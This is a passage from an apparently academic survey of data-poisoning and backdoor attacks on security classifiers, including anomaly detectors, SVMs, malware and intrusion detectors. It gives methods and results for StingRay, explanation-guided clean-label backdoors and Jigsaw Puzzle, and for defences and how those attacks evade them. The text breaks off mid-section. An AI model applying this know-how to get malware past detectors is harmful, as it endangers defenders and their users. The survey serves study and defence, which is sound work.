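Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) extended the tests in *Antidote* and proposed a replacement for the detector. They found that with moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed almost no better than random guessing. Adjusting the alarm threshold could not fix this, because any setting that caught the floods would also flag a similar share of normal traffic.

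The first of ANTIDOTE's two changes is in how it measures variation. PCA uses the variance, which squares each record's distance from the mean, so a few extreme records can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For example, the nine whole numbers from 6 to 14 have a variance of 6.7 and a median absolute deviation of 2. If an attacker raises the largest from 14 to 50, the variance rises to 167, while the median absolute deviation stays at 2.

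The second change is to the alarm threshold, which the original detector calculates as if residuals were roughly normally distributed. ANTIDOTE instead uses a distribution in which large residuals are more common, which fits real traffic better, and again estimates the distribution from medians.

In the Berkeley group's fuller tests, poisoning raised the original detector's false negative rate eight- to tenfold. Against ANTIDOTE, the same attacks succeeded about half as often, but an attacker still had a much better chance than without poisoning. The protection may be incomplete because the median can ignore extreme values only while they are a minority, and chaff can affect a large share of the week's records. ANTIDOTE was also somewhat less effective than the original detector on clean traffic.

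### Cleaning the training traffic by vote

ANTIDOTE leaves the poison in the training data and limits its influence. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, a group led from Columbia University, tried instead to remove attacks from the data before training. They started from the problem that real traffic contains attacks, and a detector trained on them will classify them as normal even if nobody intended to poison it.

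Their method relies on the observation that most attacks are brief. A worm, for example, produces a burst of traffic until administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. The method has four steps:

1. It divides a long recording of traffic into short slices and trains a separate "micro-model" on each. In the main experiment, 300 hours of traffic gave 100 slices of three hours.
2. It shows each packet from a further 100 hours of traffic to all 100 micro-models, and each votes on whether the packet is abnormal.
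3. If the share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a threshold V, it removes the packet from the training data. In the weighted version, micro-models trained on more packets count for more.
4. It trains the final detector on the remaining packets, and builds a separate "abnormal model" from the ones it removed.

An attack that occurred in only a few slices can mislead only the micro-models trained on those slices, and the others outvote them. Cretu and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic to three servers, using two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram records which short byte sequences occur in normal packets. Payl compares a packet's byte frequencies with the usual frequencies for packets of the same length. The recordings contained real attacks on web forum software, and the researchers used the final 100 hours for testing.

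| Detector and server | Attack packets detected, before and after cleaning | False positive rate, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

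Anagram missed every attack because the same attacks were in its training data. Once that data was cleaned, it caught all of them, with a small increase in false positives. Payl improved less because some of these attacks have byte frequencies close to those of normal traffic, which cleaning cannot change. Cretu and colleagues chose the slice length and threshold that worked best on these recordings, so the gains might be smaller on another network.

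Even a false-alarm rate of 0.10% means about 775 false alarms among the 775,000 test packets on www1, compared with 99 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending flagged packets to a "shadow" copy of the server that checks whether they cause an attack, much like the taint analysis that Newsome and colleagues had recommended for worms. One such monitor makes a server about 44 times slower, but if only one packet in 1,000 goes to the shadow server, the average delay rises by about 4%.

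### Poison in every slice

The vote fails if an attack is present in most of the slices. A packet stays in the training data if the share of "abnormal" votes is no higher than V. With V at 0.35 and equally weighted votes, an attacker therefore has to get at least 65 of 100 micro-models to label an attack packet as normal. A stricter threshold of 0.15 raises this to 85, but also removes more unusual legitimate traffic.

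Cretu and colleagues called this a "long-lasting training attack" and tested an extreme version by putting one of the forum attacks into all 100 slices and into the final detector's training traffic. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false positive rate did not rise, so the owner would have had no sign that anything was wrong. A single packet every three hours could be enough for the attack, because Anagram records only whether a byte sequence has occurred.

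The poison has to stay the same from one slice to the next. A polymorphic worm changes with each copy, which makes it hard to describe with a signature but also hard to pass off as normal traffic. Cretu and colleagues also planted 2,100 samples of attack code from a program that encrypts each copy differently, with 20 in each slice and 100 in the final training traffic. The micro-models voted to remove all 100, because on average 82% of the byte sequences in these samples did not appear in their training data.

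Gradual poisoning would probably also evade the vote, although Cretu and colleagues did not test it. The vote identifies traffic that is rare over time, but a Boiling Frog attacker adds traffic to every slice and changes it only slightly from one slice to the next. Longer recordings help only if they include traffic from before the attack began.

Their answer to long-lasting attacks was to have each site share its abnormal model with the others. Each site then removes from its normal model anything that another site has rejected as abnormal. An attacker may be able to poison one network for weeks, but doing the same to many networks at once takes far more resources.

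They tested this by poisoning one server at a time with each of the four attacks in their data, while the other two servers stayed clean. Poisoning had reduced the average detection rate to between 45% and 52%, and sharing restored it to 100% on all three servers. The quick method deletes every byte sequence that appears in another site's abnormal model. It took under half a minute, but it increased the false positive rate by a factor of roughly two or more, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be legitimate at another. A slower method removes the training packets that match another site's abnormal model and retrains. It took between 11 and 33 minutes and did not increase false positives.

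The test assumed that at least one partner had seen the attack and correctly rejected it. If all the sites receive the same poisoned traffic, or if the attack targets software that only one of them runs, the others have nothing useful to share. Sharing also lets a malicious partner attack the other sites by putting ordinary requests into its abnormal model. The other sites would then remove those requests from their normal models and start flagging legitimate traffic. Cretu and colleagues recognised this risk and left it to future work on reputation systems.

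*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, then aimed to automate the remaining manual work by having detectors calibrate and update themselves. This makes frequent retraining practical, but it also removes a human operator who might have noticed that the definition of "normal" was drifting.

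## Poison records computed by optimisation

Most of the attacks on Polygraph, SpamBayes and the network detectors exploited a weakness that somebody had noticed in one learner, such as Polygraph's habit of counting overlapping strings several times. From about 2012, researchers wrote programs that calculate the poison instead. The attacker describes the learner and the goal mathematically, and the program searches for the records that do the most damage. Before then, Nelson and colleagues had derived their spam attacks from an optimisation problem that they could solve by reasoning, and Kloft and Laskov had computed the best position for each record against one kind of anomaly detector. The newer methods work on general-purpose classifiers, whose response to poison is much harder to predict.

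### A problem inside a problem

The attacker's problem has two levels, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the inner and outer optimisation:

- Inner level: the defender trains on the clean records plus the poison records P, and obtains the rule *h* that minimises Σ ℓ(*h*(x), y) over all of them.
- Outer level: the attacker chooses P to maximise Σ ℓ(*h*(x), y) over a separate set of inputs, on which they want the detector to fail.

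The poison affects the attacker's sum only by changing *h*, so the attacker has to predict how the poison will change the outcome of training. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the wrong answer they want and minimises the sum instead of maximising it.

For the midpoint-threshold detector, the inner level can be solved with one line of arithmetic. The detector has 120 records labelled benign, 20 of them poison. Raising all the poison scores by one unit raises the benign mean by 20/120, or 0.167, and the threshold by half of that, 0.083. The threshold rises at this rate whatever the poison scores are, so the attacker gives every poison record the highest score the scale allows.

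Most models have no such formula, so attackers usually compute a gradient, which gives the slope for every feature of the poison record at once. Retraining the model on every candidate record is impractical because a record with hundreds of features has far too many possible values. The attacker moves the record a short way in the steepest direction, retrains the model and computes the gradient again. This is difficult because the gradient has to account for how each move changes the trained model.

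### One poison record against a support vector machine

In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out this gradient for the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on each side. For a new record x it computes

f(x) = Σ α × y × K(x′, x) + b,

and the sign of f(x) decides the class. The sum runs over the training records x′. Each has a label y of +1 or −1 and a weight α from training, K measures the similarity between two records, and b is a constant. The weight depends on where the record lies:

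- A record beyond the margin on its correct side has a weight of 0 and no influence on the boundary.
- A record exactly on the edge of the margin has a weight between 0 and a fixed maximum, C.
- A record inside the margin or on the wrong side has the maximum weight.

The attacker wants to maximise the SVM's loss on a validation set, where each record contributes max(0, 1 − y × f(x)). This loss changes more smoothly than a count of errors, which stays constant until a record crosses the boundary.

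The attack computes the gradient from two conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. For every record on the edge of the margin, y × f(x) equals 1, and over the whole training set, the values of α × y add up to 0. If the poison record moves slightly, the weights and b must shift to keep both conditions true. With *s* records on the edge, this gives *s* + 1 linear equations for *s* + 1 unknown shifts, one for the weight of each edge record and one for b. The solution gives the change in f(x) for every validation record, and therefore the direction in which to move the poison record.

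The equations hold only while no record passes from one of the three groups to another, so the attack takes small steps:

1. It copies a record from the class under attack and gives the copy the opposite label.
2. It trains the SVM on the training data plus this record.
3. It solves the equations and moves the record slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest.
4. It updates the SVM and repeats step 3 until the loss stops rising or the record reaches a set limit.

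The result is a position that no small move can improve, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits, not security data. Each SVM learned to distinguish two digits, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images of 784 pixels each. In the runs that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov show in detail, a single poison image, 1.0% of the resulting 101 training records, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The unmodified copy with its label flipped did much less damage. In one run, the attack started from a 7 labelled as a 1 and gradually straightened its lower stroke until the image resembled a 1. More poison images raised the error further, but by amounts that varied widely between runs. Each image has a lot of influence in a training set of 100, so the same 1% might do less damage to a detector trained on many thousands of records.

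The attacker in these tests knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and could choose the poison's label. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called knowing the training data generally unrealistic, but suggested that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. They left two problems unsolved. A trusted label source might not give the poison the label the attack needs, and the attacker has to find a real object with the computed features.

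### From computed features to a working file

Finding a real object that matches the computed features is easy for images of digits, because the pixels are the features. It is harder for software. An optimiser might return features for a program that calls a function but lacks the library containing it, and no working file would match them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) analyses this problem for evasion attacks. It distinguishes the feature space, where the calculation takes place, from the "problem space" of real objects, and introduces the term "side-effect features" for those that change as a by-product when the attacker alters a real file.

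The same gap weakens computed poison, as Kloft and Laskov found with their web requests. One remedy is for attackers to limit the search to changes that can be made to a real file. Adding features is usually safer than removing them, since a program can perform extra actions and still do its original job.

### Bridges between malware families

Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked Malheur under this restriction. Malheur is an open-source program that sorts malware into families by behaviour. Analysts use these families to recognise new variants and write signatures. Malheur runs each sample in an isolated environment, records which kinds of action it performs, and turns the list into a vector scaled to length 1. In the configuration the paper tested, two clusters merge if their closest members are less than a cutoff distance apart. The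 cutoff averaged 0.49 on the main data set.

One poison record can merge two families. Suppose two programs each perform ten recorded actions and have eight of them in common. Their vectors are 0.63 apart, so they stay in separate clusters. A poison program that performs all twelve actions found in either program is only 0.42 from each, and it merges the clusters. The fake flows that misled Polygraph's clustering worked similarly.

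Each action is either present or absent, so the search cannot follow a gradient. Instead, it finds the narrowest gaps between clusters and builds a record to bridge each one. The most thorough version reruns the clustering with every candidate and keeps the one that changes the grouping most. Clustering needs no labels, but a harmless program might never enter a malware collection, so Biggio, Rieck and colleagues began with real malware and only added actions.

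The main data set contained 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. Half was used to set the cutoff and the other half for the attack. A poison fraction of 2%, about 30 records, reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and 5% left a single cluster. Adding random actions to malware had no effect, because each resulting record was too far from the others and formed its own cluster.

The attack did less damage to a second set, 657 samples from five malware families of 2013, where it stopped making progress before all the clusters had merged. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues suggest that having fewer features limited the search. But the second set had 78 features and the first had 85, which seems too small a difference to be the whole explanation.

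Their figures also understate the damage to this second set. Their measure of the change in grouping reached 250, which they interpreted as 250 changed pairs among 329 samples. However, their formula takes the square root of the number of changed entries in a table of all pairs, so a value of 250 means that 62,500 of the 108,241 entries changed, or about 58%.

These tests represent a worst case. The attacker knew all the data and the cutoff, and Malheur ran in a simplified configuration. The attack also altered records of the programs' behaviour rather than the programs themselves, although Biggio, Rieck and colleagues argued that anyone who writes malware can easily make it perform extra actions.

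### Keyword counts in PDF files

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, used gradients to attack the step in which a learner chooses its features. Their main target was LASSO, a method that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty:

λ × Σ |w|,

where w is the weight of a feature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO drops those features. The attack finds its gradient in much the same way as the one on the SVM, by requiring the trained model to remain optimal as the poison record moves.

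The task was to detect malicious PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords occurred. Xiao and colleagues capped each count at 20 because an attacker who could add unlimited keywords would have unlimited influence on training. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five runs. Adding 75 poison records, or 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Two related methods with different penalties, ridge regression and the elastic net, did slightly better. Copying random training records and flipping their labels did far less damage than the computed poison.

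A much smaller attack was enough to disrupt the choice of features. With a poison fraction under 5%, or at most 15 records, the features that LASSO ranked highest overlapped with its original choice little more than a random selection would. Two random sets of 30 features out of 114 have about 8 in common. The tests support the claim that an attacker can ruin the selection. They do not support Xiao and colleagues' stronger conclusion that an attacker can control it almost arbitrarily, because the researchers did not try to make LASSO choose particular features. Ridge regression was less affected, probably because it spreads its weights over more features.

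The attack worked about equally well when the attacker calculated the poison from a different set of 300 files from the same source. The attacker therefore did not need the exact training data, but still knew the features and the algorithm. The experiment also assumed that the poison would receive the intended labels. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an attacker would have to design files that antivirus software labels as intended, and they do not report building any.

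### StingRay

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, approached the problem from the other end. Their attack, StingRay, starts with real records that already have the desired label and changes them slightly. They tested it on Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses an SVM and 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. To get one particular malicious app past Drebin, StingRay proceeds as follows:

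1. It picks a benign app whose features are already close to those of the malicious one.
2. It adds some of the malicious app's features, about ten in these tests. They need not be the suspicious ones.
3. It discards the altered app if adding it to the training data would noticeably harm the attacker's own copy of the detector.
4. It retrains the copy and repeats these steps until the copy accepts the malicious app or the number of poison apps reaches a limit, here 425, or 0.5% of the training set.
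5. It abandons the attack if the copy's overall performance has fallen too far.

The poison apps are benign and correctly labelled. The detector learns from them that features of the malicious app also occur in harmless apps.

StingRay succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attacks when the attacker had full knowledge of Drebin. The successful attacks used 77 poison apps on average, or about 0.09% of the training records. Drebin's overall performance score stayed at 99% of its previous value, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. RONI, a defence that tests each record's effect before training, caught none of the poison in the 97 successful attacks on which it could finish, because each poison app had too little effect by itself and the attack depended on their combined influence. A modified version that measured only the effect on the targeted app reversed 15% of those attacks.

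Suciu and colleagues also checked whether they could build the apps. They tried to create 25,482 by editing only the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components, but 5,850 attempts failed to produce a valid app. They submitted the other 19,632 apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines and had supplied Drebin's labels. VirusTotal labelled 7,785 of these malicious even though Drebin's data listed the original apps as benign, probably because antivirus products had changed in the meantime. It labelled 10,536 (89%) of the remaining 11,847 as benign.

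In total, 41% of the planned apps became valid files with the right label. An attacker could raise this share by first checking that the original apps still pass. The 50% success rate assumes that the attacker can change any feature, including those in the program code. A better estimate of what these files could achieve is 32%, which is StingRay's success rate when the attacker is limited to the manifest and can change only about 40% of the features.

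### What the attacker has to know

Few attackers have a copy of the detector they want to poison. They can instead train a substitute model, compute poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real detector, which is called transfer. Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model to specify what such an attacker knows and can do. The letters stand for the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training instances (records) and "leverage", the features the attacker can change. Suciu and colleagues varied these four factors one at a time for Drebin.

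| The attacker's limits | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Trains the model by a different method | 42% | 33% |
| Does not know the SVM's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has only 10% of the training records | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 other records from the same source | 36% | 29% |
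| Can change only the manifest | 32% | 32% |

Keeping the features secret protected Drebin best. An attacker who knew 60% of them would have expected 77% of attacks to succeed, but only 12% did, because the attacker's substitute model imitated the real detector poorly. Keeping the algorithm secret helped much less. This ranking may not apply to other detectors. When Suciu and colleagues hid 66% of the pixels from an attacker on an image classifier, StingRay succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% when the attacker knew everything.

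They also tested two security predictors that an attacker cannot add records to. One used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit. The simulated attacker could post tweets about other vulnerabilities in the training data but could not change the database entries, and 6% of attacks succeeded. The other predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach, partly from their presence on blacklists. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence few features and 63% of the time when the attacker could influence more. Detectors that combine several independent sources of data may therefore be harder to poison.

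Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed mathematically when attacks carry over from a substitute to the real model. They identified three factors:

- how strongly the real model reacts to small changes in its input;
- how closely the gradients of the two models point in the same direction;
- how much the substitute's loss varies with the data used to train it.

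Simple models often make better substitutes because their loss varies less, so the search for poison is less likely to settle on a position that works only because of a peculiarity in the attacker's own data. The analysis also suggests penalising large weights during training as a defence, so that the real model reacts less strongly. However, even the least informed attacker whom Demontis and colleagues consider knows the features, and the Drebin results show how much can depend on that knowledge.

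### Neural networks and the choice of test

For a neural network, solving the inner problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to the poison. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced a way to approximate the gradient without fully solving the inner problem. A later method, MetaPoison, aimed to make the poison transfer better and attract less notice. Other attacks, such as "feature collision", avoid the two-level problem. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled image until the network's internal representation of it almost matches that of the target image. A network trained on the altered image then tends to give the target the altered image's label.

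Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the high success rates first reported for many of these attacks depended heavily on the test conditions. They reproduced several attacks on image classifiers and changed one condition at a time, usually with 100 trials per test. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in its original set-up, but in 51% when the defender trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, which is standard practice. Its success rate was below 20% against a type of network that the attacker had not used to calculate the poison, and 7% when the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had expected. The success rate of a related attack, "convex polytope", fell from 88% to 19% with the cropped and flipped copies.

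Newer attacks did better, but not under all conditions. When 25 of the 2,500 training images were poison, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a network the attacker knew and 8.5% of the time against unfamiliar ones. When the defender trained a network from scratch with 500 poison images, Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials, while the other five attacks in that test succeeded in less than 3%.

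Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poison fraction is a poor basis for comparing attacks. When they held the fraction at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed without a consistent pattern. The 1% in the digit experiment, the 20% for PDF files and the 0.09% for Drebin therefore do not show which detector is easiest to poison. These attacks also had different goals, since StingRay had to change only one decision.

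Their tests covered only images, and some of the conditions, such as flipping, have no obvious equivalent for malware. The poor results against unfamiliar networks are more relevant, because StingRay also became less effective when the attacker's substitute was a poor match.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that requires no knowledge of the target model. The attacker makes small changes to real files so that antivirus engines mislabel them, and the detector then learns from them. In a controlled test with 13 antivirus engines, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average, with a poison fraction of 0.06% for each target. If this holds outside the test, keeping a detector's features secret would offer much less protection than the StingRay results suggest, because the attacker would need to understand the antivirus engines instead of the detector.

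## Hidden triggers in malware and intrusion detectors

StingRay, the attack by Suciu and colleagues, gets one chosen malicious app past a detector. A backdoor can do the same for any malware that carries the trigger, which is usually a combination of feature values that is rare in ordinary files. The attacker plants this combination in benign training files and later adds it to malware. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the general idea for image-recognition neural networks in *BadNets* (2017).

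### How a rare combination comes to mean "benign"

Suppose a detector gives points for a file's features and blocks any file with a total above zero. It wrongly blocks some benign installers that look like malware and score 3. An attacker submits 100 of these installers, correctly labeled benign, all with the same odd combination of header values, which no other file has. Training can fix all 100 errors by giving the combination −5 points, which lowers each installer's score to −2. Malware that scores 4 then passes with −1 if its author adds the combination.

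A detector's owner is unlikely to notice a backdoor, because ordinary test files don't contain the trigger and their scores hardly change. Researchers therefore measure both attack success rate and clean accuracy. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, and clean accuracy as the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. Studies of malware detectors often count only malware that the detector would catch without the backdoor, so that the detector's ordinary misses don't inflate the success rate.

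### Trigger-carrying files in a shared feed

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021), Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied how an outsider could plant a backdoor in a commercial malware detector. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so they often rely on public upload platforms, where antivirus engines set the labels. The attacker uploads harmless programs with the trigger added, so the attack works with correct labels.

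To choose the trigger, the attacker must know which features influence the detector most. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. It divides the model's score for a file among the file's features, with positive amounts for features that suggest malware and negative amounts for those that suggest a benign file. Adding up these amounts over many files shows which features matter most. Because SHAP works on many types of model, the attack does too.

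They compared two strategies. The "independent" strategy picks influential features and gives each a value that is rare or has little influence on the model's output. Few genuine files have such values, so a small number of poison files can determine how the model treats those values. The "combined" strategy picks values that already occur together in benign files, which makes the poison files harder to distinguish from genuine ones.

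The main tests used EMBER, a public data set with 2,351 features for each of 1.1 million Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them benign. Severi and colleagues attacked LightGBM, a detector made of 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a neural network they designed. The table shows the attack success rate with 6,000 poison files, or 1% of all training files and 2% of the benign ones.

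| Detector and number of features in the trigger | Independent strategy | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 8 | 97% | 76% |
| LightGBM, 16 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| EmberNN, 16 | 63% | 89% |
| EmberNN, 32 | 80% | 95% |
| EmberNN, 128 | 98% | 99% |

LightGBM's clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 points. Even with 1,500 poison files (0.25% of the training set), an eight-feature trigger let 69% of the malware evade detection.

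EmberNN was harder to attack, and the size of the trigger mattered more than the amount of poison. Extra poison sometimes weakened the attack. With the independent strategy and a 16-feature trigger, the success rate fell from 79% with 3,000 poison files to 46% with 12,000. Severi and colleagues do not explain this drop.

The attacker did not need access to the real detector. A trigger calculated on EmberNN cut LightGBM's detection of triggered malware by about 82% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. But every version of the attack assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used. In the StingRay tests on Drebin, this was the knowledge that mattered most.

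### When the files still have to run

In these tests the attacker could change any feature, but real programs are much less flexible. EMBER hashes most of its features, condensing long lists of names and strings into a fixed number of counts, and producing a chosen count by editing a file is very hard. Only 35 features can be edited directly, and some of these depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also increases its total number of sections. Severi and colleagues were left with 17 features that they could change separately, using an editing tool they had written.

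They call the resulting loss slight, but their figures vary. In the runs they used to test defences, with a 1% poisoning rate, the independent strategy got 41% to 44% of triggered malware past LightGBM, and the combined strategy got 17% past it. In another experiment, an attacker who could only send files to the model and read its answers had an average success rate of 55%, compared with almost 100% in the earlier attack with 16 freely chosen features.

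To check that the files still worked, they applied LightGBM's trigger to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in an isolated environment. The tool failed on 25 of the benign programs, usually because the file was already larger than the trigger required. The other 75 still behaved as benign, and scans with ESET and Norton antivirus did not change any of their labels. Of the malicious programs, 93 showed malicious behaviour before editing and 47 still did afterwards. An attacker can discard the failures or write programs that suit the trigger, so these losses probably would not prevent an attack.

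Severi and colleagues also attacked a PDF malware detector and the Android detector Drebin, using only changes meant to keep the files working. With 30-feature triggers, the attack's success rate averaged 79% on the PDF detector with 1.5% poisoned data and 57% on Drebin with 2%. The Drebin trigger only added permissions and hardware requirements to an app's manifest.

### Searching the training files for poison

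All the poison files in such an attack share the same trigger, so a defender might be able to find them before training. Severi and colleagues tested three methods:

- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags files that end up alone after only a few splits.
- HDBSCAN, a clustering method, looks for unusually tight groups of similar files.
- Spectral signatures look for files that stand out along the main direction of variation in the data. In this test the method discarded the 15% of benign files with the highest scores.

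Each method examined only the 32 most important features, on the assumption that the attacker would use some of them. The table shows how many of the 6,000 poison files and roughly 300,000 genuine benign files each method removed from LightGBM's training set. The independent strategy is the version that uses values that have little weight in the model's decisions.

| Method | Independent strategy: poison removed | Independent strategy: genuine files removed | Combined strategy: poison removed | Combined strategy: genuine files removed |
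|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |
| HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |

Isolation Forest found all the poison from the independent strategy and removed only about 4% of the genuine benign files. When it used all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 16% of the poison and 15% of the genuine files, hardly better than choosing at random. None of the methods worked against the combined strategy, and HDBSCAN removed a larger share of the genuine files (38%) than of the poison (27%).

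These results suggest that an attacker must choose between a strong backdoor that is easy to find and a well-hidden one that protects only 17% of the malware. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker can avoid much of this trade-off by choosing which benign files to poison. They used LightGBM, a poison rate of 1% and triggers limited to 17 editable features. The table shows their results on the 2018 version of EMBER.

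| Values in the trigger | Random benign files: attack success | Random benign files: poison found | Malware-like benign files: attack success | Malware-like benign files: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 78% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Values from Severi and colleagues' combined strategy | 47% | 0.1% | 87% | 0% |
| Values from typical benign files | 6% | Under 0.1% | 43% | 0% |

The "poison found" columns give the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest detected. Malware-like files probably work better because, as in the points example, the detector is already wrong or uncertain about them, so learning the trigger improves its training results more. The choice of files mattered even more on 64-bit Windows programs from the 2024 version of EMBER. Rare values succeeded 16% of the time when added to random benign files and 99% of the time when added to malware-like ones.

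Utomo and colleagues ran each test three times, and some results varied widely. The 78%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. They changed only the lists of features and did not build working programs, so their 87% is not directly comparable with what an attacker could achieve with real files.

### A trigger that protects one author's malware

A defender can also inspect the finished model. MNTD trains thousands of models on a small part of the data, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their outputs on a set of test inputs. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested MNTD against the combined strategy that had evaded the data filters. MNTD achieved an AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious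 than a random clean one. The test favoured the defender somewhat, because the poison fraction was 4% and MNTD used knowledge of which features an attacker could edit.

Yang and colleagues then designed Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that would be harder to find. They reasoned that malware authors want to protect their own programs and have little reason to protect anyone else's. The trigger is meant to work only in combination with features that one author's programs usually share, so it should have no effect in another author's malware.

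The attacker computes the trigger by solving a two-level problem like those in the optimisation attacks, alternating between adjusting the trigger and retraining their own copy of the detector. The aim is a trigger that lets the attacker's malware pass while the detector still blocks other malware and accepts benign apps. The poison consists of correctly labelled benign apps with the trigger added.

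The tests used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, and a neural network with 10,000 features. A family stood in for one author's malware. The poison made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Yang and colleagues attacked on behalf of ten randomly chosen families, including these four:

| Protected family | Its own malware that passed with the trigger | Other malware that passed with the same trigger |
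|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |

The detector's performance on clean apps stayed almost the same. Cussul's trigger also helped much of the other malware evade detection, probably because the features common in Cussul are also common in other families.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a universal backdoor, which protected any malware that carried the trigger. MNTD detected it with an AUC of 0.960, but its AUC against the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoors for three families was between 0.52 and 0.55, little better than guessing. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, which suggests that a trigger is dominating the result. Its AUC fell from 0.801 for the universal backdoor to below 0.5 for Jigsaw Puzzle. Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse also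 failed.

These methods generally assume that a trigger works on every input of a class, and MNTD was trained on backdoors of that kind. A selective backdoor changes the model's output on fewer inputs, so a test input is less likely to reveal it. A defender could test one malware family at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could divide a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger.

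Selectivity may not be the whole explanation, however. The Cussul backdoor worked on two thirds of the other malware and still evaded MNTD. The comparison also gave MNTD an advantage against the universal backdoor, whose trigger used the features most typical of benign apps. For that test, MNTD was trained on triggers made from the same group of features. For Jigsaw Puzzle, it was trained on triggers drawn at random from all 10,000 features, a much larger range.

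The attack also worked with triggers made from real code. Yang and colleagues found usable pieces of code in benign apps for 2,171 features. With triggers built from these, between 79% and 93% of the malware in three families passed, and MNTD again did little better than guessing. In a separate test, at least 88% of a family's malware passed with the trigger even though the training data included about two thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious. But Yang and colleagues divided the apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so the tests do not show how long a backdoor would last as malware and benign apps change.

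### Backdoors in network flow records

Many intrusion detectors work from flow records, which summarise each connection by measurements such as its duration, the number of packets and the gaps between them. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use model explanations to plant backdoors in these detectors. The attack worked with correctly labelled poison that made up a very small fraction of the training data. The paper also used a statistical model of traffic to generate less conspicuous triggers.

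Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data created effective backdoors. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public data set with over 80 features per flow, and a neural network with five hidden layers. The backdoors made four kinds of attack traffic look benign: botnets, brute-force password guessing, and two types of denial of service.

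A poison fraction of 0.001% is 10 records per million. Spelter and colleagues do not report the size of their training set or the number of poison records. They do not say whether they changed the labels of those records. If they did, the attack would require control over labelling, unlike the attacks on EMBER and Android.

The claim of high success at 0.001% also depends on the attack and the trigger. For brute-force attacks, the results were:

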